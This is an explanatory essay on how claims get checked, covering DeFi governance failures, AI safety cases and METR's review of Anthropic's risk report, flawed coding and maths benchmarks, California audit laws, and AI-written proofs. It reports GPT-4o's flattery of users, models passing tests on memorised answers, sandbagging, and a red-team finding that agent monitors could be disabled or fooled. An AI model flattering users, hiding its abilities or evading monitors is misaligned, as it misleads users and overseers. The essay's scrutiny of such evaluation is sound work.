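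The voting rules also slowed the repair. Any change took at least seven days, from the first review through the vote to a final waiting period. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021) explains that the delay was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through. In this case, it also prevented a quick fix to a bug that was already public. Tally, which runs a website for such votes, reported that 280,000 tokens seemed to be at risk at first, but that more kept flowing into the faulty part of the program. By mid-October, users had returned about 163,000 tokens and left another 130,000 unclaimed. About 200,000 tokens, worth roughly $60 million, were still missing.

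Compound's community responded by voting on who should check its code. In December 2021 it approved a long-term partnership with OpenZeppelin, a security company whose auditors would examine selected proposals. The company first audited the code already in use (OpenZeppelin, 2022). A small group of trusted members can also pause the program in an emergency, and cylon, PGov and RexShinka (2025) note that this group had recently gained the power to cancel malicious proposals. Token holders still decide on proposals, but they no longer rely on the vote to find mistakes.

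### Code that changed after the vote

Compound's bug was an honest mistake, but in May 2023 somebody deceived the voters of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. The attacker described a proposal as using the same logic as one the voters had already approved, but had added a function that could delete the proposal's code.

After the proposal passed, the attacker deleted the code and put different code at the same address on the blockchain. The voters had approved the address, so the system ran whatever code was there. The new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones, which was enough to control all further decisions. A few days later the attacker proposed to give up this control, and that proposal also passed.

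Even a voter who read every line would not have found the instruction that created false votes, because it did not exist yet. To recognise the danger, a reader had to know that an address can be reused and ask why a routine proposal needed to delete itself, which an auditor would have had reason to ask. A simple rule that the system runs only the exact code people voted on would have blocked this attack whether or not anyone noticed the extra function.

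### When users prefer the wrong model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and in early May it published a review of what had gone wrong.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The results were favourable, as were the company's automatic evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than this vague impression and released the version, which its review called the wrong decision.

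User approval also helped cause the problem. The update was the first to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra training signal. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them, so a model that learns from their ratings can learn to agree.

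The ratings were probably quite accurate as a record of what people liked at that moment, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence of whether the model gave good advice. Someone who asks about a foolish business plan and hears that it is brilliant cannot easily tell that the answer is bad, and may be more likely than not to rate it well. This is the case in the last column of Condorcet's table, where adding voters makes a wrong result more certain.

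By OpenAI's account, the expert testers had not specifically flagged flattery in their hands-on testing. But they had said that something felt wrong, which gave the company a reason to look further, and favourable ratings from users did not remove that reason. Asking the testers for examples would have taken little effort. OpenAI later promised to take such concerns more seriously and to let them block a release even when the numbers look good.

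### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, makes decisions in a way that avoids this mistake, at least in principle. The chair of a working group looks for *rough consensus* instead of counting votes, and sometimes asks the people in the room to hum for or against a proposal to gauge opinion. Pete Resnick explained the idea in RFC 7282, published in 2014.

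In Resnick's account, a group has rough consensus when it has dealt with every objection, even if it hasn't satisfied everyone who objected. Suppose a hundred engineers support a design and five object that it will fail on slow connections. If nobody can answer the five, the group doesn't have rough consensus. But if the group has examined the objection and found good reasons to reject it, the group can go ahead while the five still disagree. Resnick even allows that five people might prevail over a hundred, for example if the hundred only repeat an objection that the five have already answered.

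This approach handles flaws that are hard to spot much better than a vote does. If 6 readers out of 101 notice a flaw, the group has to address what they found, and the other 95 cannot simply outvote them. Recruiting supporters also becomes less useful, because a hundred new people add nothing unless they bring a new argument.

The weak point is that somebody must decide whether the group has really answered an objection. In 2025 this led to a bitter dispute in the group responsible for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The group was considering a draft that would let computers agree on secret keys using only ML-KEM, a new method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Most systems already using ML-KEM combined it with an older method, so that an attacker would have to break both.

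The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein objected that it was reckless to drop the older method, which adds little overhead. He could cite SIKE, which had been broken after eleven years. Supporters replied that some users wanted the simpler version, that nobody would have to use it, and that the draft did not recommend it for general use. The chairs decided that there was consensus to adopt the draft as a basis for further work.

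By Bernstein's count, about twenty people supported adoption and seven opposed it. He complained that this was not consensus and that nobody had properly answered the objections. He says the official who first reviewed his complaint upheld the chairs' decision and pointed to the large majority in favour. If so, that part of the reply was poor by Resnick's standard, because the size of a majority does not answer an objection. But the supporters had also given reasons, and the two sides disagreed about whether those reasons were good enough. Bernstein appealed, and the argument continued later that year when the chairs asked whether the draft was ready for publication.

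Rough consensus can therefore go wrong if the chair judges badly. It is a way to make sure that a group uses what its members have found, so it cannot help when nobody has noticed the flaw.

### What a vote can settle

Many disputes about software are about what people want, and a vote may be the best available way to settle them. Compound's voters were entitled to decide, in Proposal 62, whether to reward borrowers and lenders at different rates, because that was a choice about the purpose of the system. But their votes could not change whether the new code did this correctly, which was a question of fact.

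The vote on Proposal 63 also shows the difference. Suspending rewards would have protected the remaining tokens but disrupted other services that collected rewards automatically for their users. Tally reports that some people voted against it because they cared more about keeping those services running than about the tokens still at risk. No auditor could have told them they were wrong, and the same is true of another question Compound's members discussed that autumn, how much financial risk the system should take.

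These are questions of validation, because their answers determine what the specification should require. A vote, unlike a correct proof, can also give people a reason to accept a decision they dislike. If a reporting program's customers all depend on the same monthly report, they could vote on whether it should include a project that ends on the 20th, and the minority would at least have had a say.

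Even so, a group can vote its way to a specification that no program can meet. Suppose three managers of a payment system vote on three statements:

| | "Payments over €1,000 are high-risk" | "Every high-risk payment needs two signatures" | "Payments over €1,000 need two signatures" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

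Each manager's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The first two statements imply the third, which the majority rejects. An automatic solver could find this contradiction at once, but it could not determine which of the three decisions the managers should give up. They would have to discuss it and vote again.

Anyone who wanted to verify a system by vote would also have to decide who gets to vote. On Compound, people who hold a lot of COMP have more say than people who only lend or borrow. An airliner's passengers have no vote on its software, and a majority of them could not reasonably agree to a cheaper design that endangers the few at the back.

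## How do experts check AI systems that cannot be proved safe?

Experts test the system, gather other evidence about what it can do, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside reviewers may then examine part of the argument. Developers of language models work this way because no proof covers what a model will do for every user, and users can give high ratings to flattery.

### From a threshold to a decision

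A developer first names a harm and sets a threshold, a level of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. It then runs *evaluations*, which test whether a model has reached that level, and publishes the results in a *system card* when it releases the model. Anthropic's broader *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, and describes its safeguards as well as its test results. The company expects to publish such a report every three to six months.

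One evaluation in the report measured how much Claude helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had two days to write a plan. One group could use the internet but not Claude, while the other had a version of Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The first group scored 25 per cent and the second 63 per cent, although every participant made critical mistakes.

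The result fell short of Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. But the 63 per cent had a margin of 13 points in either direction, so the ratio could be anywhere between 2 and 3 even if the first group's score was exact. Anthropic gave the model stronger safeguards anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three parts. A *claim* is a statement about the system that is either true or false, *evidence* is information such as test results, and an *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

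They also explain why AI models fit this tradition poorly. Aircraft engineers design a control system to a precise specification and can list in advance the ways it might fail. The developers of a language model discover many of its abilities only after training it. They often have no agreed right answer to compare its output with, so they argue that the model is no worse than some existing system. A safety case can also become outdated when the model changes. If a hospital builds an assistant on another company's model and the supplier updates it, the hospital's safety case describes a system the hospital no longer uses.

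Anthropic's report makes an argument of this kind about automated research. The company worries that AI models could one day do most of the work of scientists and engineers. Progress might then become so fast that one country, or the AI systems themselves, gained overwhelming power. The claim is that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, is very low. The argument has four steps:

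1. A catastrophe of this kind requires a model that can fully automate research in an important field.
2. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early warning for the others.
3. Opus 4.6 cannot replace even an entry-level AI researcher at Anthropic.
4. Therefore it cannot fully automate research in any important field.

Most of the evidence supports the third step:

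| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public programming benchmark | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| First internal set of research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal set of research tasks | Scored 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody believed that the model met the threshold |
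| Tracking of how fast models improve | Fairly steady progress, with low confidence |

The score of 0.613 meant only that this test could no longer rule out the possibility that the model could do a researcher's job. The person who designed the tests had chosen the threshold of 0.6 by judgement, and a threshold of 0.62 would have reversed the result. The first set of tasks was also nearly exhausted, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey. Staff said that the model could not manage a vague task lasting a week and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

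This case therefore relies on expert judgement at almost every point. Somebody had to decide that AI research is a good early warning, that 0.6 is the right score, that these 16 people could judge the model, and that the results together justify the words "very low".

### What METR found in Anthropic's argument

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, began an official review of this part of the report on 6 March 2026. Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document containing its own internal review, some of its monitoring results, the staff survey questions and details of how it had followed up the answers. METR also had material from its earlier review of a separate Anthropic report on sabotage, which it had seen unredacted (METR, 2026). It ran no new tests of the model for this review but drew on earlier measurements of how long a software task Claude models can complete.

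In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but did not agree that the report had established it. METR found several faults in the survey that was the main evidence.

The key survey question was whether modest improvements to the software around Opus 4.6 could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40 per cent, they would all have chosen "unlikely", so even a unanimous answer could not show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting people write any percentage.

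Five of the 16 had chosen a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up the reassuring answers in the same way. Asking only those with alarming answers would correct misunderstandings that made the model look too capable, but not those that made it look less capable than it was. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had received only summaries of these conversations.

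One of the five did not directly answer the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had nevertheless written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that fifteen had put the chance below 50 per cent and one had not answered.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read in the opening sentence that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that people can judge such things accurately in any case, because its own experiments had shown how hard it is for programmers to estimate how AI affects their work. It considered the small number of respondents a lesser problem. If one in ten of Anthropic's staff had thought that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would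 still have had about a 19 per cent chance of including none of them.

METR also disagreed with the argument's first two steps, so better survey answers would not have been enough to support it. Progress could become dangerously fast without full automation if a model carried out every experiment and analysed every result while people only chose the direction of research. Anthropic had also given no argument that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in biology or computer security. METR thought it probably would be, but said it lacked the expertise in those fields to investigate.

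Evidence from outside the report led METR to accept the conclusion that the risk was very low. People had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a whole field of research. METR's own tests also supported the conclusion. Without this evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it became available only because the model was already in public use. A reviewer deciding before release whether a much more capable model was safe would have had no comparable evidence. METR also had to state that its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model.

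METR expected its review to lead Anthropic to make two corrections to the report. Anthropic would make clear that one person had not answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's software. METR therefore wrote one version of its review for the original report and another for the corrected one. METR (2026) published both in May and advised readers to use the first. Neither correction strengthened the evidence, so the main objections remained in both versions.

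### A benchmark can have the wrong answers

A benchmark is also a specification, because its tests define what counts as a correct answer. People can write those tests badly, so a benchmark is not necessarily more objective than a survey.

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems reported in open-source projects. The model sees the report and the code, but not the tests. Its repair must pass tests that the original program failed, without breaking anything that already worked. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to remove faulty problems. Three of them independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified.

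In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described an audit of 138 of these problems, which an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or 82 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | They reject correct repairs that differ in some detail from the original one |
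| Tests too wide | 18.8% | They require something that the problem report does not mention |
| Other faults | 5.1% | Various |

One problem required a program to use the type information in Python code when drawing diagrams. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentioned. A programmer who solved the problem correctly but chose another name would fail. Another report described one missing answer in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three faults. Models often fixed the fault they had read about but failed because of the other two.

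The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that were hard for o3, so the share in the whole collection could be much lower. Still, the 82 problems are 16.4 per cent of the 500, so a model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the tests may explain some of this apparent slowdown in progress.

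A model can also pass a faulty test for a bad reason. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem report did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the project's release notes. All the models OpenAI examined, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which they must have seen during training.

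Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, while unfair tests make it look less capable. Unfair tests are the greater danger in a safety case like Anthropic's, which cites Opus 4.6's failure to solve about 24 of 45 problems as a sign that the model has limits. Unfair tests may have caused some of those failures, but OpenAI's audit gives no figure for those 45 problems, so the size of the effect is unknown.

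OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. Within months, models' pass rate on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent, and OpenAI had begun to audit that benchmark too.

Experts can miss errors even in mathematics, where most questions have definite answers. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected version, released in June after people had checked the collection thoroughly. Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

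Experts who were looking for errors had missed both sets. The later reviewers had an advantage because strong models had by then attempted the problems many times. When a capable model keeps giving an answer that the benchmark rejects, people have a reason to check whether the model or the benchmark is wrong. Benchmarks, like mathematical proofs, improve through use, but people may rely on a benchmark's scores for years before its errors are found.

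### What the new laws ask auditors to check

California's governor signed SB 813, a law about outside auditors of AI, on 9 September 2026 (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for *independent verification organisations*, auditors whom the state recognises as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems. These auditors must report their methods and funding sources to the agency and the legislature every year. The agency must also have a procedure for removing auditors that prove careless or biased.

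The California law does not require any developer to hire an auditor. It defines an audit narrowly, as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs to comply with state law. Another California law already requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. So an auditor could find that a developer had promised to run a certain test on each model, had run it every time and had kept good records. The developer would pass the audit even if the test could not detect a dangerous model, because the audit would verify that the developer had followed its own plan without validating the plan itself.

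A recognised auditor may also examine how a model behaves, since the agency must consider whether the auditor has the expertise to do so. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, describes these organisations as able to test models before release, but they can do so only if a developer invites them.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft of the bill would have let private bodies certify models as safe. If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. A later draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, separated minimum standards for obeying the law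 from advanced standards for safety. The final text drops both the certificates and the two levels of standards. Under it, an audit that follows the recognised standards is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case.

The legislature also passed AB 1405, which creates a state registry and imposes requirements on anyone who offers AI audits, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. CalMatters' summary adds that auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have a financial interest that could affect their judgement. They also may not punish employees who report wrongdoing. These rules govern auditors' conduct but do not specify how much of a model's behaviour auditors must examine.

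Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), sees the two bills as the groundwork for compulsory audits. For now, developers decide how much access to give outsiders. The White House accord of September 2026 and the developers' pledges to accept *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a company with access to its systems, are also voluntary.

An evaluator working inside a company can test things that no document would reveal. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have detected the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would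 find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors can read their notes.

### How independent are the auditors?

Outsiders usually see only what the developer chooses to show them. Anthropic removes passages from its public reports that could help someone misuse a model or would reveal business secrets without enough benefit to the public. Both reasons are legitimate, but readers of the public version cannot tell whether a missing passage would have changed their minds. Anthropic does let some outside reviewers read the full text.

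A reviewer who has seen the full text can tell readers whether the redactions hide anything important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the redacted information it left out was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but it has less reason than the four companies to hide bad news about them.

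The developer may also control whether a review appears at all. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the automated research section and to redact sensitive information. It used neither power, and METR published a critical review. However, the public sees only the reviews that companies allow, so one critical review doesn't show that vetoes are harmless. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which gave some protection because people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

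Not every report gets an outside review. The commentator thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust with authority to request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 report had not requested one.

Financial independence is harder to secure. SB 813 allows an auditor to accept the market rate from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but the auditor may still want the company to hire it again. Even unpaid work can depend on the developer for resources. When METR investigated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in which OpenAI's models had taken part, it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. According to the news item from McNerney's office, METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as those in the attack.

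That arrangement had two weaknesses. A reviewer who needs such help again may hesitate to offend the company, and related models tend to miss the same things. But refusing the credits might have meant examining far fewer of the records. A public fund, or a levy on all large developers, could pay for the computing without making auditors dependent on the company they are investigating. Auditors could also check a sample of the findings by hand or with a different company's model.

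Epoch AI is in a similar position, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch has disclosed both facts and published its corrections. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it helps other researchers see which results they should try to reproduce.

Expertise is also scarce. METR could judge a survey about AI research but not the automation of biology, and few organisations could judge both. Anthropic's report draws on several bodies for biological risks, including Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Dividing the work among specialists is sensible, but somebody must then check the steps that connect their findings. METR found that Anthropic's argument was weakest at a step of this kind, where it used evidence about AI research to support a claim about every other field.

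### Could a model hide what it can do?

A model might notice a test and behave differently. It might refuse less often, follow rules more carefully, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A strong result shows that a model has an ability, unless it memorised the answers. A weak result may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did not know how to bring it out, or that the model concealed it. Claims that a model *cannot* do something are therefore the weakest part of a safety case, and Anthropic's argument about automated research depends on such a claim.

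Anthropic considered whether Opus 4.6 could be hiding dangerous goals from its testers. It did not believe that the model had consistent dangerous goals or was good enough at deception to invalidate the safety evidence. The company admitted that its methods suit today's models and that more capable ones may be better at subverting tests and monitoring.

Experts can use evidence from ordinary use, because people will eventually notice if a model that behaves well in tests behaves badly with customers. This works only for harms that people would notice and could still repair. Experts can also test whether safeguards would hold if a model tried to get round them. METR did this inside Anthropic with a person playing the misbehaving model, so the result did not depend on an AI system showing its true abilities in a test. The reassuring part of the result, however, depends on models continuing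 to write down their plans where a monitor can read them.

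## What happens when AI produces claims faster than experts can read them?

Experts check the claims that interest them, and the others remain unchecked. The clearest examples in 2026 came from mathematics, where OpenAI published AI-written results in three different ways within five months. The first result came with an explanation by mathematicians. Ten more followed in August with machine-checked proofs but little human review, and in October the company released 722 manuscripts in a single day.

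### A counterexample that mathematicians rewrote

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points arranged as a unit square give four such pairs, but arranged as two equilateral triangles sharing a side, they give five. For large n, a grid gives many such pairs. In a grid of whole-number points, each point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5: four along the grid lines and eight diagonally, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns these into unit distances, about 6n pairs in all. Some larger distances give each point even more neighbours, so the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any fixed ε above 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough.

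On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had found arrangements with more than n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above 0. Nobody could confirm this by drawing points and counting. If δ were 0.01, n would have to be 10¹⁰⁰ for the extra factor n^δ to reach 10.

In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves. The proof and an overview take only about four pages, and the paper traces the main ideas to earlier work in number theory. It appeared on the day of the announcement, but the mathematicians had more than a day to write it. OpenAI had given several mathematicians early access, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

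Other researchers soon used the result, and by August OpenAI could list five later papers that did so, including one that claims to disprove a well-known conjecture about sums and products of real numbers. People already understood the argument by June, when Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced a complete Lean proof that he had steered ChatGPT to write.

Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem* quotes a warning from Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, that the result does not show how often AI has claimed to have a proof and been wrong. One success in ten attempts is less reason to trust the next claim than one success in one, but the announcement looks the same in both cases.

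### Ten proofs and 218 definitions

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* appeared on 1 August. An internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, found the arguments, using tokens that would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's price. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for the results being correct.

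Kallel and El Louadi compare this release with the one in May. They separate three layers of verification that people often run together when they call a proof "verified":

| Layer | Question | Who can check it | The August results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid derivation | Does every step follow? | A kernel | Lean proofs with no unproved steps |
| Faithful statement | Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians asked? | Someone who knows both the field and Lean | Reviewed by an AI agent, according to OpenAI's records |
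| Significance | Is the result new, important and properly credited? | Other mathematicians, over time | Disputes about credit |

The second layer may take longer to check than its length suggests. The Lean proofs are 379 times as long as the statements, and the statement about Connes's rigidity conjecture takes only 223 lines. Kallel and El Louadi think the right reader could read those lines in an afternoon. But the lines contain 22 of the release's 218 custom definitions, and judging whether they together express the conjecture could take days.

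One of the 22 shows what this work involves. Lean sorts mathematical objects into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes. The Lean definition of "property (T)", a condition in the conjecture, covers only spaces in the same universe as the group, while the usual definition has no such limit. Kallel and El Louadi leave it to an expert to decide whether this matters. It should not, but only someone who knows the theory would see why. The groups are countable, and for a countable group it is enough to consider spaces in the lowest universe.

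These measurements deserve some caution because Kallel is a strategy consultant, El Louadi works at a management institute, and they give the May paper five authors instead of nine. But their byte counts produce the ratio they report, and anyone can repeat the measurements because the files are public. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) used an earlier copy of the same files and also report that the main proofs have no unproved steps. Their result supports the first layer but not the count of definitions.

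Problems with the third layer appeared within days. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, told Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*) that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from his 2016 paper but presents it as original. Another result established that some groups are not *sofic*, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a certain way. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, although OpenAI had first announced, in wording it later corrected, that none of the ten problems had seen progress for at least a decade. A kernel cannot detect a missing citation, which does not affect whether a theorem is true.

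### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

A *group* is a set of operations in which any two can be done in a row and each can be undone by an operation in the set. Mathematicians can build an algebra from any group, called its group von Neumann algebra, which sometimes loses information about the group. For example, moving the hand of a four-hour clock and flipping a pair of light switches each give a group of four operations. It takes four one-hour steps to return the hand to its start, whereas flipping any combination of switches twice restores them. The groups are different, but they have the same algebra.

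Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that this cannot happen if the group meets two conditions. One is property (T), which rules out certain actions that nearly fix a direction in space without fixing any exactly. The other is having infinite conjugacy classes (ICC). A conjugate of an operation g is the result of undoing some operation h, doing g and then doing h again. In an ICC group, every operation except "do nothing" has infinitely many conjugates. The clock is not ICC because the order of its steps makes no difference, so each step's only conjugate is itself.

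OpenAI's counterexample uses the same idea as the clock and the switches, inside much larger groups. Zhou (2026) explains in *ICC property (T) groups without W∗-superrigidity* that only one of the two groups contains operations that must be repeated four times to return to the start.

J. L. Nielsen published an objection the next day. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026) reports that he traced the proof through 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of the groups meets neither condition. In his view, the lemmas about ICC applied to a transformed version of the group and did not cover some elements of the original that commute with every element and so are conjugate only to themselves. He admitted that he had not independently checked the other group.

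Nielsen also wrote his objections in Lean. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) was still sharing his abstract in September, in which he claims that the code compiles without gaps and that the conjecture "remains open". Both sides therefore had machine-checked proofs. If Lean's kernel is sound, the two proofs cannot contradict each other about the same groups, so at least one side must have formalised something other than what it described, and the kernel cannot determine which.

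Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted Nielsen and that commentators found an apparent error in his group theory. Some people asked language models who was right. After four weeks, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had read the 223 lines and explained what they meant.

Better evidence came from Zhou, who was working at the same time as OpenAI and, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, constructed another pair of groups that refutes the conjecture. Zhou's paper describes OpenAI's groups as meeting both conditions. In it, Zhou thanks Cyril Houdayer and Yehuda Shalom, two specialists whose work the paper builds on, for comments, though this does not mean that they checked the proof. The two constructions share a mechanism and both relied on OpenAI models, so they are less independent than two human proofs might be, but Zhou personally revised and checked the argument.

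The conjecture is therefore very probably false, even if OpenAI's proof has a flaw. OpenAI also claimed a stronger result, an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra. As of 10 September, Sienicki and Sienicki knew of nobody who had independently reproduced this result, and the review project they examined had only one report on it, which was favourable. Weisstein points out in the online reference entry *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* that the family answers Sorin Popa's separate question of whether only finitely many such groups can share an algebra. Zhou's pair cannot answer that question, so the answer still depends on OpenAI's proof.

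### Is the supply of readers fixed?

Kallel and El Louadi think disputes like this will become normal because the number of qualified readers cannot grow as fast as the number of claims. Suppose a field has 20 specialists who can each spend five days a year checking claims, and each claim takes one specialist five days. Together they can check 20 claims a year. If AI systems produce 100 in a year, 80 have to wait. Halving the time for each check would raise the number checked to 40, and doubling the number of specialists as well would raise it to 80.

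They explicitly assume that both numbers will stay fixed for the next few years, but events since August only partly fit that assumption. The review project had collected 18 assessments of the ten results by 27 August. Francesco Fournier-Facio used the same criterion as OpenAI's non-sofic construction to find a different source of examples, and two other mathematicians extended the method. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities checked a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Readers can evidently find time for results that they want to use or that are widely discussed.

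A new theorem can also make it unnecessary to check an old proof. The closest vector problem asks for the point of a regular lattice nearest to a given target, and one of the ten results shows that even an approximate answer is hard to compute. OpenAI's theorem covers errors up to a factor of n^(1/400), where n is the dimension. Sienicki and Sienicki report that Song raised the factor to almost n^(1/8). For a lattice with a million dimensions, that is an increase from about 1.04 to about 5.6. If Song's theorem is right and uses the same definitions, it implies OpenAI's theorem, even if no one has checked OpenAI's proof.

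However, three of the ten chapters had only one assessment each, including the chapter on Connes's conjecture. Two assessments of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture found no error, but one asked for major revision because several steps were too compressed to check.

Software might make checking faster, but it can also create work. An early audit of the chapter on quantum games reported what looked like a serious mistake. In the manuscript, a bar over a symbol showed that it meant the probability of failure. A program that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the auditors read the symbol as the probability of success. They had grounds for a counterexample to the altered formula, but withdrew the objection after looking at the original page.

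The supply of expert readers grows unevenly and more slowly than AI output, and it can also shrink. After OpenAI's release in October, the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with the company.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. A specialist who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years. A hundred specialists could finish in two months, but only if they included a suitable reader for each manuscript.

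An OpenAI representative said that about half of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveyed 38 of the most prominent families and listed the main result as formalised in 19, two of them after only a partial look. Xie did not run any of the Lean code. OpenAI's catalogue lists the review status of its formal proofs as "unchecked", so someone may still need to read the statement of a result that has a Lean proof.

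The first withdrawals came a day after publication. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. The company said its own audit had found the problem, but a later Infobae article credits outside experts.

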